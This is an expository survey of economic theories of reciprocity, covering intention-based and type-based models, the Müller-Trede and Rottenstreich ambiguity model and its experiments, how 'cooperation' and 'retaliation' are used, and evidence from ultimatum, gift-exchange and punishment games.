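Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger built a model of this kind for games with successive moves in 2004. In the dilemma above, suppose A cooperates and expects B to repay him. He means to give B 5, when he could have defected and left him with 2. The midpoint between these is 3.5, so A's kindness is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. B can now give A either 5 or 0, with a midpoint of 2.5, so B's kindness is 2.5 if he cooperates and −2.5 if he defects. B's utility is his money plus Y times A's kindness times his own, where Y measures how much he cares about reciprocity. He cooperates if

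5 + Y × 1.5 × 2.5 ≥ 7 − Y × 1.5 × 2.5,

which means that Y must be at least about 0.27. If A defects, his kindness is negative, and B defects whatever his Y is.

Now suppose A cooperates although he expects B to defect. He means to give B 7 instead of 2, so his kindness rises to 2.5 and the threshold for Y falls to 0.16. A person with Y = 0.2 would repay an A who expected nothing in return, but not an A who was counting on repayment, even though the moves and the money are the same in both cases. In ordinary game theory, a player's payoff depends only on what everyone does. Fehr and Schmidt explain that these models therefore need "psychological game theory", in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs.

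Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich (2025) point out in *Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous* that in Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, a person gets no credit for an action from which he stands to profit materially, however much it helps the other person. If A expects B to return the favour, he is hoping for 5 instead of 2, so B owes him nothing. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, A gets full credit as long as his action exposes him to a possible loss, which it does here because B could leave him with 0. Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model instead compares what A gives B with what A keeps for himself, and discounts the result if A could not change their relative positions.

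David Levine's 1998 model concerns A's character. Levine gives each player a number between −1 and 1 for how altruistic or spiteful he is. B's weight on A's money depends both on his own number, a_B, and on what he believes A's number, a_A, to be:

weight = (a_B + r · a_A) / (1 + r).

Here r, between 0 and 1, measures how much B cares about A's character. In the dilemma, B cooperates if the weight is at least 0.4, for the same reason as the altruist above. Suppose a_B = 0.2 and r = 1. If B sees A cooperate and concludes that a_A is about 0.7, the weight is 0.45 and he cooperates. If he sees A defect and concludes that a_A is about 0, the weight is 0.1 and he defects. B again behaves like a strong reciprocator, and ordinary game theory can describe him because he is only inferring a fixed trait.

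The two approaches differ on how people respond to someone who is good to others. If B sees A give money to a stranger, B learns that A is generous, and on Levine's theory this makes him more willing to help A. On the intention-based theories, B has no favour to return, because A did nothing for him. The approaches also differ on a taxi driver who overcharges a passenger but is well known for driving his elderly neighbours for free. The passenger has reason to resent the overcharging, but less reason to think the driver a bad man, given how he treats his neighbours.

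The results from computer-chosen offers and from changing the proposer's options cannot settle this disagreement. Both count against pure inequity aversion, but Levine could explain them as easily as Rabin. A responder learns a good deal about a proposer's character from an offer of 2 when the proposer could have offered 5, but nothing from an offer chosen by a computer.

Ultimatum experiments in which each person plays both roles are more useful. On Levine's theory, spiteful people should make low offers and reject low offers, while altruists should make generous offers and accept almost anything, so people who offer more should demand less. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich report the opposite from two studies, in which people who offered more tended to demand more. In the original ultimatum experiment by Güth and colleagues in 1982, the correlation between what people offered and the least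 they would accept was 0.30, just short of conventional significance. Blanco and colleagues found a clearer correlation of 0.40 in 2011. Inequity aversion could produce this pattern as well, if people who dislike being ahead also tend to dislike being behind.

### When the motive is unclear

Many favours could be kind or calculating. For example, a freelancer might give a project to an acquaintance who could do more with it than he could. If she has a project that would suit him better, she may wonder whether he wants to help her or wants her project in return.

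People seem to discount favours that may be strategic. Orhun (2018), in *Perceived motives and reciprocity*, found in two experiments that people repaid the same helpful act less when the helper was more likely to have had a strategic reason. *Reciprocating to Strategic Kindness* describes the same effect and links it to a lower opinion of the helper's altruism. This link fits Levine's approach better than a purely intention-based one.

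Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich argue that people often see a favour as partly kind and partly selfish, whereas earlier theories of reciprocity assume they judge it to be one or the other. Their model gives each player's action a motivation score based on whom it helps and whom it hurts, compared with what the player could have done instead.

| | The action costs him money | The action also earns him money |
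|---|---|---|
| **It helps the other player** | 1 | 1 − θ |
| **It hurts the other player** | −1 | −1 + θ |

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the observer's scepticism. At θ = 0 he takes every favour at face value, and at θ = 1 he gives no credit for a favour that also benefits the person who does it. If a player has several alternatives, his score is the average over all those that would change the other player's payoff. B's total utility is

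v_B = u_B + λ · M_B · M_A · u_A,

where u_B and u_A are the two players' utilities from their own money, M_B and M_A are the scores B assigns to his own action and to A's, and λ measures how much he cares about repaying treatment in kind.

They apply the model to what they call a handoff game. A can take a sum for himself, leaving B with nothing, or hand control to B, who then divides 70 between them. B can be generous, giving A 50 and keeping 20, or he can give A 20 and keep 50. In one version, the sum A could take is 35. If he expects B to be generous, he hopes to gain 15 by handing over control, so his motive is ambiguous and his score is 1 − θ. In the other version, the sum is 70. Handing over control leaves A worse off even if B is generous, so self-interest can't be his motive and his score is 1.

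B's generosity costs him 30 and scores 1. Keeping the larger share hurts A but earns B money, so it scores −1 + θ. Treating utility as equal to money, B is generous if

20 + 50λM_A ≥ 50 − 20λ(1 − θ)M_A.

With θ = 0.5, this requires λ ≥ 0.5 when A gave up 70 and λ ≥ 1 when A gave up 35, so more people should be generous in the first case. If A had no move, M_A is zero and B has no favour to repay, though he may still give for other reasons.

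The experiment used these payoffs in US cents. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich recruited 7,792 American adults online and kept the 6,983 who passed two attention checks. Some of them were dictators, who chose between the same two splits without the other person moving first.

| What the first mover gave up | λ needed for generosity (θ = 0.5) | People who chose the generous split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (he had no choice) | No λ is enough | 19.8% |
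| 35 cents | 1 | 50.7% |
| 70 cents | 0.5 | 59.2% |

Both increases are statistically significant, and none of the rival theories predicts both. Rabin's theory predicts no difference between the first two rows, because it doesn't treat a first mover who hopes to gain as kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory and Falk and Fischbacher's both predict no difference between the last two. Levine's predicts no generosity, because B would have to give up 30 cents to give A 30 more, and Levine assumes that nobody values another person's money as much as their own.

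Inequity aversion does not explain the result any better. Both splits leave a gap of 30, so an inequity-averse B compares 20 − 30α with 50 − 30β, and the second is always larger because β is below 1. The main strength of the design is that it rules out this explanation. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a second mover can remove the inequality by cooperating, but here he gives up 30 cents and ends up with less than the other player. About half of the second movers did so anyway.

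The results are weaker evidence about motives than the model might suggest. Generosity rose by 31 percentage points when the first mover had done B a favour of any kind, and by only another 8.5 points when his motive was unambiguous. Even those 8.5 points may have another explanation. A first mover who gets 20 cents has lost 50 if he gave up 70, but only 15 if he gave up 35. Some second movers may have been reluctant to leave a person so much worse off, whatever they thought of his reasons.

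The larger increase may also reflect motives other than gratitude. Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, criticise the leading models for leaving out external motives such as social pressure and social image. A person who has received a favour may share because he would feel awkward if he didn't, rather than because the favour made him care more about the giver. He expects no material return, so his sharing still counts as strong reciprocity. But he doesn't quite fit Fehr and Schmidt's description of someone who responds to kindness because he perceives it as kind.

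Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's second experiment varied how quickly a favour came. Two players each had $2 to keep or give away, and the experimenters added $2 to any gift. In the standard version, one player moved first and the other replied. In the other version, either player could move at any time during a countdown of 20, 60 or 120 seconds, and the first move stopped the clock. A player who gave at once passed up the chance to wait for the other's gift and keep everything, for a total of $6. His kindness was therefore less ambiguous than that of a player who gave near the end.

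The 235 participants were students. In the standard version, 21 of 31 second movers (68%) repaid a gift. When the gift came in the first fifth of the countdown, 30 of 33 did (91%). Since the sums of money were the same, neither inequity aversion nor a wish to maximise the total explains the difference. The estimated repayment rate also fell the later the gift came, from 97% for an instant gift to 8% for one just before time ran out. That decline is weaker evidence, because people who received a late gift had chosen not to give early and may already have been less generous.

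An earlier study, *Testing theories of reciprocity* by Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini, gives less support to the idea that motives matter. It compared two versions of a gift-exchange game in which first movers could give away up to 20 tokens. In one version, first movers knew that the recipient could give something back. In the other, they learned this only after they had chosen, so their gifts couldn't have been tactical. If people care about motives, recipients should have repaid the second kind of gift much more generously, but on average they repaid it only a little more.

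Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich reply that people disagree about which gifts are kind. Consider someone who gives 5 of his 20 tokens when he can't expect a return. Comparing his gift with each of the 15 larger ones he could have made scores −1 + θ, and comparing it with each of the 5 smaller ones scores 1. The average is −0.5 + 0.75θ, so the gift seems kind to a recipient whose θ is above 2/3 and mean to a more trusting one, whose θ is below 2/3. The average response can then hide strong individual reactions, but the average difference would also be small if most recipients hardly thought about motives. Measuring each recipient's scepticism separately would help to decide between these explanations.

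A recipient who wants to keep the money could also use ambiguity as an excuse, telling himself that the other person was only being tactical. Galvan and Sanfey (2024), in *Reciprocity in ambiguous situations*, studied a related uncertainty, in which people decided how much to return to unfamiliar partners without knowing how trusting those partners were. Participants relied on their experience of how trusting earlier partners had been, rather than justifying lower returns by assuming that the new partners were untrusting.

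The model covers only the returning of favours, not of harms. If both players are unkind, both scores are negative and their product is positive, so B would be happier the more money A had. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich accept that this makes no sense for revenge and suggest adding the scores to Rabin's model or to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's instead.

A new explanation for why cooperation collapses towards the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length is that players may see their partners' earlier cooperation as self-interested. Many economists have taken the collapse as evidence against a taste for repaying good treatment, since a player with such a taste should still want to reward a partner who has cooperated for nine rounds out of ten. But the partner had a selfish reason to cooperate in each of those nine rounds. A player who thinks the partner cooperated only for tactical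 reasons may feel that he owes nothing in round ten, even if he would gladly have repaid the same act from a stranger in a one-shot game.

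## Are "cooperation" and "retaliation" used consistently?

Game theorists use "cooperation" both for a player who cooperates for nine rounds because he expects to gain later and for a stranger who returns a favour in a one-shot game. In one passage, though, Fehr and Schmidt seem to reserve the word for the player who expects to gain. They write that reciprocity "differs fundamentally from 'cooperative' or 'retaliatory' behavior in repeated interactions" that people engage in for future material benefits. If both words apply only to weak reciprocity, a responder who angrily refuses a low offer from someone he will never meet again is not retaliating, though most English speakers would say he is.

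Nobody seems to have written a paper about this pair of words. Researchers argue mainly about the related terms "reciprocity", "altruism" and "punishment", and their usage of "cooperation" and "retaliation" has to be inferred from those arguments.

### The passage and its earlier versions

Fehr and Gächter drew the same contrast in *Fairness and Retaliation* (2000), and Fehr and Fischbacher drew it in *Why Social Preferences Matter* in nearly the same words as the 2006 chapter. But after mentioning "cooperative" and "retaliatory" behaviour in repeated interactions, *Why Social Preferences Matter* adds that "these behaviours arise because actors expect future material benefits from their actions". Taken literally, this means that nobody in a repeated interaction ever cooperates for another reason. The 2006 sentence covers only behaviour motivated by future benefits. Fehr and Schmidt may just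 have been shortening the passage, but their wording is better because a regular taxi customer can also cooperate out of honesty.

Elsewhere the same economists use both words for people who expect no gain. *Fairness and Retaliation* is about reciprocity. In 2002, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter described people who "retaliate or cooperate when it is costly" and brings no later reward.

| Text | Wording | Does the person expect to gain? |
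|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, 2000 (title) | "Retaliation" | No |
| Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter, 2002 | "retaliate or cooperate" | No |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002 (the contrast) | "cooperative", "retaliatory" | Yes |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002 (a page later) | "conditional cooperation" | Not necessarily |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002 (on selfish people) | "co-operative" | Yes |
| Fehr and Schmidt, 2006 (abstract) | "taste for mutual cooperation" | No |
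| Fehr and Schmidt, 2006 (the contrast) | "cooperative", "retaliatory" | Yes |

The quotation marks in the contrast probably work like those in a "free" gift that comes with a subscription, warning the reader that the behaviour looks like cooperation or retaliation but serves the person's own interests. On that reading, these economists' wording is loose, but their distinction between the two motives is unaffected. If the marks were instead meant to turn two ordinary words into technical terms for weak reciprocity, the economists repeatedly broke their own rule.

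### A motive and a setting

The 2006 passage links each label to both a motive and a setting. That gives four combinations, but the passage names only two.

| | One-shot interaction | Repeated interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts for future material gain** | No label | "Cooperative" or "retaliatory" behaviour; weak reciprocity |
| **Responds to kindness or hostility, gain or no gain** | Strong reciprocity | No label |

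The top left cell is nearly empty because a one-shot interaction offers no future gain. A person can belong there only by mistake, for example if he tips a driver he wrongly expects to need again.

The bottom right cell, which matters more, contains the regular customer who pays his driver every morning and would also pay on the day before he moved abroad. Fehr and Schmidt associate his setting with weak reciprocity, but he fits their definition of a reciprocal person, which mentions only how someone responds to kind and hostile acts. Fehr and Fischbacher's version of the contrast also covers him, because it describes someone who responds to friendly or hostile acts "even if no material gains can be expected". Reuben and Suetens call his strategy strong reciprocity when a second mover in their repeated prisoner's dilemma repays cooperation whether or not the round is the last.

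This seems the sensible choice, since otherwise the customer would become a strong reciprocator only on his final ride, without any change in his character. But it makes strong reciprocity a claim about what a person would do with no future gain to expect, and nobody can observe that on a day when the customer expects to ride again. He may also have both motives at once. If he is grateful to his driver and also wants a ride tomorrow, he acts partly for gain, though he would pay without it.

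Retaliation raises the same difficulty. In Sobel's example, Paul, an executive with more than ten years at a company, loses his job when business turns bad. He destroys vital documents on his last day and keeps sabotaging computer files until the company catches him six months later. He may be taking revenge on Marsha, the boss who fired him, or he may be investing in a reputation among future employers as someone not to push around.

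The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a worker retaliates to build a reputation, he wants people to know what he did, and he has less reason to bother if he is close to retirement. If he retaliates because he feels unjustly treated, his age should matter little, but it should matter whether Marsha had any choice, warned him and rewarded his service. Marsha should change the incentives workers face after they leave if she thinks they retaliate for gain, or treat them better while they are still there if she thinks they resent unfair treatment.

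Sobel thinks such tests can reject a precise version of either explanation, but that someone attached to one type can usually invent another version that fits the data.

### What "cooperation" can mean

In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperation" names a move, so a player who makes that move has cooperated even if he was calculating, confused or choosing at random.

"Cooperation" can also describe what two players achieve together. If A cooperates and B defects, A has made a cooperative move, but the two have not cooperated with each other. The two meanings can therefore give different rates of cooperation. If 60% of players cooperate, and an experimenter pairs them at random without letting them see each other's choices, only about 36% of the pairs will reach mutual cooperation.

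Fehr and Schmidt use "taste for mutual cooperation" to mean a motive. A person with this taste may still defect because he expects his partner to defect and does not want to be the only one who cooperates. A selfish person may cooperate because he expects to gain from it, so we cannot infer the motive from the move or the outcome.

Biologists need a definition of cooperation that applies to organisms without motives. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines it as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung is useful to dung beetles, but producing it is not cooperation, because elephants did not evolve to produce it for the beetles' benefit. Two species of bacteria that simply feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either. They would be if one had evolved to produce more waste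 because this helped the other species, which then produced more waste in return.

West and colleagues use a scheme from Hamilton that sorts social behaviour into four types by its effects on the number of offspring the actor and the recipient have over their lifetimes. Altruism lowers the actor's number and raises the recipient's, selfishness does the reverse, spite lowers both, and "mutual benefit" raises both. Cooperation can be either altruistic or mutually beneficial. Some biologists use the word only for behaviour that benefits both sides, but this would settle by definition whether animals that help raise others' young gain from doing so, which many researchers are trying to find out.

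Under this scheme, reciprocal altruism is not altruism. If the giver loses 1 by doing a favour and later gains 4 from one done in return, he gains 3 over his lifetime. Hamilton thought Trivers had chosen the wrong name. Strong reciprocity has no fixed place in the scheme, because it can help or harm either party.

Whether an act counts as altruistic also depends on whom the actor is compared with. Suppose each of four individuals has one unit of food, and one of them puts his unit into a joint effort that doubles it and shares the result equally. He ends with 0.5 units and the others with 1.5 each. Under some models of strong reciprocity, including one by Gintis, he would count as altruistic because he does worse than the rest of his group. But suppose groups with more food are more likely to survive, and an individual's success is his share of his group's food multiplied by the group's chance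 of surviving. His share is 0.5/5 = 0.1, while each member of a group where nobody contributes has a share of 0.25. He therefore does better than the members of that group if it is less than 40% as likely to survive as his own. West and colleagues would then call his contribution mutually beneficial, whatever his motive.

### What "retaliation" can mean

A tit-for-tat player retaliates only by ceasing to cooperate. Turner describes the strategy this way in *On Retaliation*, but his own concept of retaliation is much wider. It ranges from refusing to speak to someone to extreme violence, and includes insults and claims for compensation. A driver who demands the fare a passenger owes him could be retaliating in Turner's sense, though an economist would probably say he was collecting a debt.

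Other authors use "retaliation" for punishment. Sigmund's (2007) *Punish or Perish?* is subtitled "Retaliation and Collaboration Among Humans". Withdrawal and costly punishment are easy to confuse here because both leave the wrongdoer worse off, but only costly punishment also leaves the punisher worse off.

In Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, "retaliation" covers hitting back at a punisher, so the retaliator may be the free-rider. In Wolff's model, this kind of retaliation evolves by itself, and punishment can raise the level of cooperation but cannot keep everyone cooperating once random mutations occur. Retaliation by a punished free-rider can therefore undermine cooperation, whereas retaliation by a tit-for-tat player protects it.

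Revenge is a motive, whereas withdrawal and costly punishment are methods that people can use with or without a wish for revenge. Turner reports that some authors distinguish strictly between retaliation, which aims to restore a just balance, and revenge, which springs from vengefulness. He accepts that the distinction may help analysis but says the empirical evidence does not support it. People who retaliate may well want both justice and satisfaction, and cite whichever motive sounds better.

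Biologists classify punishment by its effects instead. West and colleagues call it selfish if it benefits the punisher by making the punisher's group more cooperative, altruistic if it makes the offender more cooperative towards the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it harms those relatives' competitors. They therefore object to the phrase "altruistic punishment" unless a detailed analysis justifies it. Economists who use the phrase for someone who pays to punish and gets no money back may be right about the money, but that does not show how punishing affects the number of offspring.

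### Other pairs of labels

Sobel contrasts instrumental reciprocity with intrinsic reciprocity, a willingness to give up some of one's own consumption in response to kindness or unkindness. He equates the first with Gintis's weak reciprocity and the second with strong reciprocity. His terms have the advantage of not depending on the setting, so the honest regular customer is an intrinsic reciprocator on every ride, including his last.

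Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, use the same pair and describe intrinsic reciprocity as backward-looking and instrumental reciprocity as forward-looking. This description is helpful as long as it refers to motives. Tit-for-tat is backward-looking as behaviour, but a selfish player may adopt it entirely for the sake of later rounds.

Some motives fit neither of Sobel's terms. A person who gives in to the social pressure that Malmendier and her co-authors discuss may not want to reward kindness, and is not seeking material profit either.

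Reuben and Suetens divide cooperation into strategic and non-strategic. It is strategic if the prospect of future interaction is the person's only motive. All other cooperation is non-strategic, including that of the customer who is grateful and also wants a ride tomorrow. A second mover who cooperates in a round he knows to be the last must have some non-strategic motive, so the last round provides a clean test. But non-strategic cooperation is broader than strong reciprocity, because it includes people who cooperate with everyone, even partners who have just defected. The terms also have no counterpart for retaliation.

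A later experiment shows how easily a term for a motive can become a term for a pattern of behaviour. *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) defines instrumental reciprocity as returning cooperation only if there may be another round. Pairs of students played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, then a second time with probability 0.5. Each player earned 37 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 50.

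Suppose the first mover has cooperated. If the second mover cooperates too, he gives up 50 − 37 = 13 points. At best, his cooperation leads the first mover to cooperate again in the second round, so that he can defect and earn 50 instead of 25. The second round happens only half the time, so this gain is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points on average. Cooperating in the first round therefore lowers the second mover's expected earnings, whatever he believes about his partner.

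Even so, 19% of second movers' strategies late in the experiment were to return cooperation in the first round and defect in the second. The figure was 6% in a version where mutual cooperation earned only 30 points, so that cooperating in the first round meant giving up 20 points.

These players were not strong reciprocators, because they planned to exploit a cooperative partner in the second round. Whether they were weak reciprocators depends on the definition. Guala's description of the models requires weak reciprocity to be actually profitable, which would exclude them. A definition that requires only the hope of profit would include a player who miscalculated. Reuben and Suetens also suggest that people may follow a rule of thumb for building a reputation, learned over their lives. A player who followed such a rule without thinking about gain would not fit Fehr and Schmidt's description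 of weak reciprocity, even though his choices would look exactly like it.

"Reciprocity" sometimes refers only to behaviour and sometimes also to the motive behind it. In *Reciprocity in Economic Games*, Culp and Schumacher (2011) use it for the amount that a trustee sends back in a trust game. They then ask why he returns money, and argue that economists have considered only desires and ignored the possibility that he acts on a reason, such as the thought that he ought to return something. Fehr and Schmidt include part of the motive in their definition, so a trustee who returned money only to earn more later would not be reciprocal.

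### Five acts

The table below applies the labels to particular cases to show where they conflict. The second column uses a strict reading of the 2006 passage, as if "cooperative" and "retaliatory" were technical terms.

| Act | Strict reading of the 2006 passage | Kind of act | Sobel's term | Reuben and Suetens's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular customer pays only to be sure of tomorrow's ride | "Cooperative" | Cooperative move | Instrumental | Strategic |
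| A regular customer pays out of gratitude, and would do so on his last ride | Neither | Cooperative move | Intrinsic | Non-strategic |
| A driver stops picking up a customer who keeps cheating him, to save money | "Retaliatory" | Withdrawal | Instrumental, if it is reciprocity at all | None |
| A responder angrily refuses 2 out of 10 in a one-shot game | Neither | Costly punishment | Intrinsic | None |
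| A responder refuses 2 out of 10 to get better offers from the same proposer tomorrow | "Retaliatory" | Costly punishment | Instrumental | None |

The two customers pay the same fare and the two responders refuse the same offer, so a label for the motive would distinguish the members of each pair, but a label for the act would not. The strict reading also conflicts with the earlier phrase about people who "retaliate or cooperate when it is costly" without reward. That phrase fits the grateful customer and the angry responder, the only two people in the table to whom neither word applies under the strict reading.

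The table has no column for West and colleagues' scheme because the scheme depends on how an act affects the number of children a person eventually has, and none of these descriptions includes that information. Paying a fare, for example, might raise or lower that number, and we can't tell which from a description of the ride.

### Does context settle the meaning?

The obvious defence of inconsistent use is that readers work out the sense from context. In a report on a prisoner's dilemma experiment, "60% cooperated" plainly refers to a move in the game. Nobody who reads *Fairness and Retaliation* is likely to think it claims that people retaliate only for profit.

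Several biologists have complained that arguing about words wastes time. *The reciprocity controversy* (Carter, 2014) concludes that the long dispute over whether animals reciprocate owes more to semantics than to disagreement about theory or observable behaviour. A blog post, *The use of the terms “reciprocity” and “reciprocal altruism” in biology* (2012), makes the same complaint. It favours asking what stops partners from cheating and what cues animals use when they decide whether to help. Researchers can investigate both questions without deciding what counts as reciprocity.

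Context helps less when a reader moves between disciplines. In *What Is Reciprocity?*, Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2023) collected 34 terms for kinds of reciprocity and asked 85 experts on cooperation, from five disciplines, whether 30 of the definitions described reciprocity. The experts thought the word "reciprocity" useful and necessary but agreed little on what it covers. They largely agreed that giving without any expectation of repayment is not reciprocity.

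"Negative reciprocity" has different meanings in economics and anthropology. Economists use it for returning harm with harm. Sobel notes that the anthropologists Sahlins and Service used it for ordinary self-interested dealing, and he proposes "destructive" and "constructive" reciprocity to avoid confusion. In the survey by Guevara Beltran and colleagues, negative reciprocity fell into a group of unconditional transfers, in which nobody expects repayment.

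Context also fails to make the meaning clear when someone carries a conclusion from one setting to another, as in the following argument. Selfish players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma retaliate against a partner who has switched to permanent defection. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is retaliation. Therefore, a selfish responder who may meet the same proposer again will refuse low offers.

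Both premises are true in some sense of "retaliate", but the conclusion doesn't follow. Withdrawing from a permanent defector pays immediately, so a selfish player does it however unlikely another round is. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 loses 2 immediately and has to earn it back. Suppose a refusal would raise every later offer from 2 to 5, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. He can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds and gains 3 in each, so refusing pays only if

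3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4.

At δ = 0.3, a selfish responder accepts the 2, but a selfish player in the dilemma still stops cooperating with the defector. The argument seemed to work only because "retaliation" meant withdrawing cooperation in the first premise and costly punishment in the second.

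## What one-shot experiments show and what they assume

A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 from an anonymous stranger goes home 2 poorer than he needed to. Economists use choices like this to argue that people return favours and harms even when they expect to gain nothing. The full argument has six steps:

1. The experimenter knows which choice earns the subject the most money.
2. The subject understands this too.
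3. The subject believes that his choice will not affect how anyone treats him later.
4. He chooses something else.
5. So he was not acting for material gain.
6. So he was returning kindness or harm.

Fehr and Schmidt argue that simple games let researchers infer motives because the selfish choice is "salient and easy to understand", and conclude that people who reject it care about more than their own payoff. Showing that these people are motivated by reciprocity takes further evidence, since altruists, spiteful people and people who dislike inequality also give up money.

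### What people do

Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger (1997), in *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device*, ran a gift-exchange experiment with 141 students. According to *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, 2003), each employer offered a wage between 0 and 100 and named the effort he wanted, and the first worker to agree got the job. The worker could then choose any effort from 0.1 to 1, whatever he had promised. The employer earned 100 times the effort, minus the wage. Minimum effort cost the worker nothing, and full effort cost him 18. A worker who chose 0.4 instead of the minimum gave up 4 to earn his employer 30 more. Each pairing was one-shot, and nobody learned who his partner was.

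Selfish players would settle on a wage of 1 and minimum effort, which leaves the worker with 1 and the employer with 9. Workers in the experiment earned 35 on average after the cost of effort, and they worked harder when the wage was higher. But in 83% of the contracts the worker did less than he had promised.

In a second version, employers saw the worker's effort and could then spend 1 to raise or lower his payoff by 2.5. A selfish employer would do neither, since he would not deal with that worker again. But employers punished workers 68% of the time when they did less than they had promised, and rewarded them 70% of the time when they did more and 41% of the time when they did exactly what they had promised. Average effort rose from 0.37 to 0.65. The share of contracts in which workers fell short dropped to 26%, and the share in which they exceeded their promises rose from 3% to 38%.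 Total payoffs rose by 40%, even after subtracting what workers lost through punishment.

The extra effort in the second version is poor evidence of reciprocity, because workers had a selfish reason to please their employers. The employers' rewards and punishments are better evidence, since the employers moved last. In the first version the workers moved last, so their effort is the better evidence there. Gintis and colleagues accept that purely selfish employers could have offered the generous wages in that version, hoping to profit from harder work.

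In the gift-exchange studies that Fehr and Schmidt review, often about 40% of workers, and sometimes more than half, put in more effort when they were paid more. Many others always made the selfish choice or seemed to stray from it at random.

The main evidence for negative reciprocity comes from the ultimatum game. Across hundreds of experiments, most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, and responders rejected offers below 20% about 40% to 60% of the time. The risk of rejection can make generosity profitable. A proposer who offers 1 out of 10 and faces a 50% chance of rejection earns 4.5 on average, whereas an even split earns 5 if the responder is sure to accept.

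The power-to-take game lets responders choose how severely to punish. A taker announces what share of a responder's income he will take, and the responder can destroy some of that income before he does. When takers demanded about 80%, responders destroyed roughly half. Facing an 80% demand, a responder with an income of 10 who destroys half keeps 1 instead of 2 to reduce the taker's gain from 8 to 4.

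Raising the stakes changed behaviour little in these experiments. In ultimatum games in Indonesia, where subjects could earn the equivalent of three months' income, proposers offered the same share as at lower stakes, and responders rejected offers only slightly less often. A gift-exchange experiment in Moscow found no significant difference in behaviour between subjects who earned about one week's income and those who earned about ten weeks'. People might still become more selfish if a house or a career were at stake, but as Fehr and Schmidt point out, most economic decisions involve much less than three months' income.

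### Punishment among partners, strangers and bystanders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter had groups of four play a public goods game in which each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member. Some subjects ("partners") stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others ("strangers") joined a new random group each round. Each subject played both with and without the option to punish other members by paying to reduce their payoffs.

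| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 38% | 85% |
| Strangers | 19% | 58% |

Partners had a selfish reason to punish, because a free-rider who began contributing would benefit the punisher's own group. Strangers had almost no such reason, yet they punished free-riding almost as strongly. If people punished mainly for future gain, strangers should have punished much less. The higher contributions among partners suggest that the prospect of later rounds together still mattered for cooperation.

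The strangers in that experiment could be grouped with the same person again, though they would not have recognised him. Fehr and Gächter ruled this out in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), in which 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and never met the same person twice in either condition. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the person punished. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once and 34% more than five times. If a free-rider contributed more after being punished, only his later groups benefited, and these never included the punisher.

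In about three quarters of these punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less, as one would expect of reciprocators. The remaining quarter needs another explanation, such as spite or revenge for earlier punishment.

Bystanders also punish. In the third-party game described earlier, about 60% of third parties punished allocators who gave away less than half of their 100 units. When an allocator gave nothing, third parties spent 14 units on average, which cost him 42. In 2002, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter had put the average at 9, which would have cost him 27. With either figure, an allocator who kept everything still ended with at least 58 units, compared with 50 if he shared equally.

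Third parties punished more harshly when they were themselves recipients in a separate dictator game, and allocators then no longer gained by giving less than half. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that these third parties found it easier to sympathise with the recipient. Recipients who could punish the allocator directly did so more severely than third parties did, so a personal grievance seems to add to the punishment that disapproval alone produces.

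### Does the experimenter know the selfish choice?

Subjects may think about obligations that aren't part of the game, even though the experimenter sets the payoffs and so ought to know which choice pays best. For example, in a study of 15 small-scale societies by Henrich and colleagues, many proposers among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea offered more than half the money in the ultimatum game, and responders often refused.

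In these societies, anyone who accepts a gift, even one he didn't ask for, must repay it when the giver chooses and is subordinate to the giver until he does. A responder who refuses an offer of 6 out of 10 may be avoiding such a debt. If so, he isn't returning harm for harm, and although he gives up money in the game, he may not expect to be worse off overall.

The usual reply is that the games were anonymous, so nobody could have collected the debt. The responder was therefore unlikely to be calculating his later obligations correctly, but he may still have refused because he was following a rule about large gifts rather than out of hostility.

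In the same study, people in some societies hardly punished at all. Machiguenga proposers in Peru offered 26% on average, and responders rejected almost no offers. Gintis and colleagues say that in every society the proposers, the responders or both behaved reciprocally. For the Machiguenga, this claim has to rest on the proposers, who moved first and so weren't responding to anything.

### Do subjects understand the game?

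Some economists have explained rejections as slow learning, although a responder can hardly fail to see that 2 is more than 0. In models by Roth and Erev and by Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, everybody cares only about money. Refusing a low offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot, so responders learn to accept low offers more slowly than proposers learn to raise them. Once low offers become rare, responders have few chances to learn. In simulations, players often take thousands of rounds to come close to the selfish prediction.

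Fehr and Schmidt reply that the responder's decision is too simple for people to keep getting it wrong. They also point out that proposers seem to predict rejections well, which is hard to explain if players find better choices only by trial and error.

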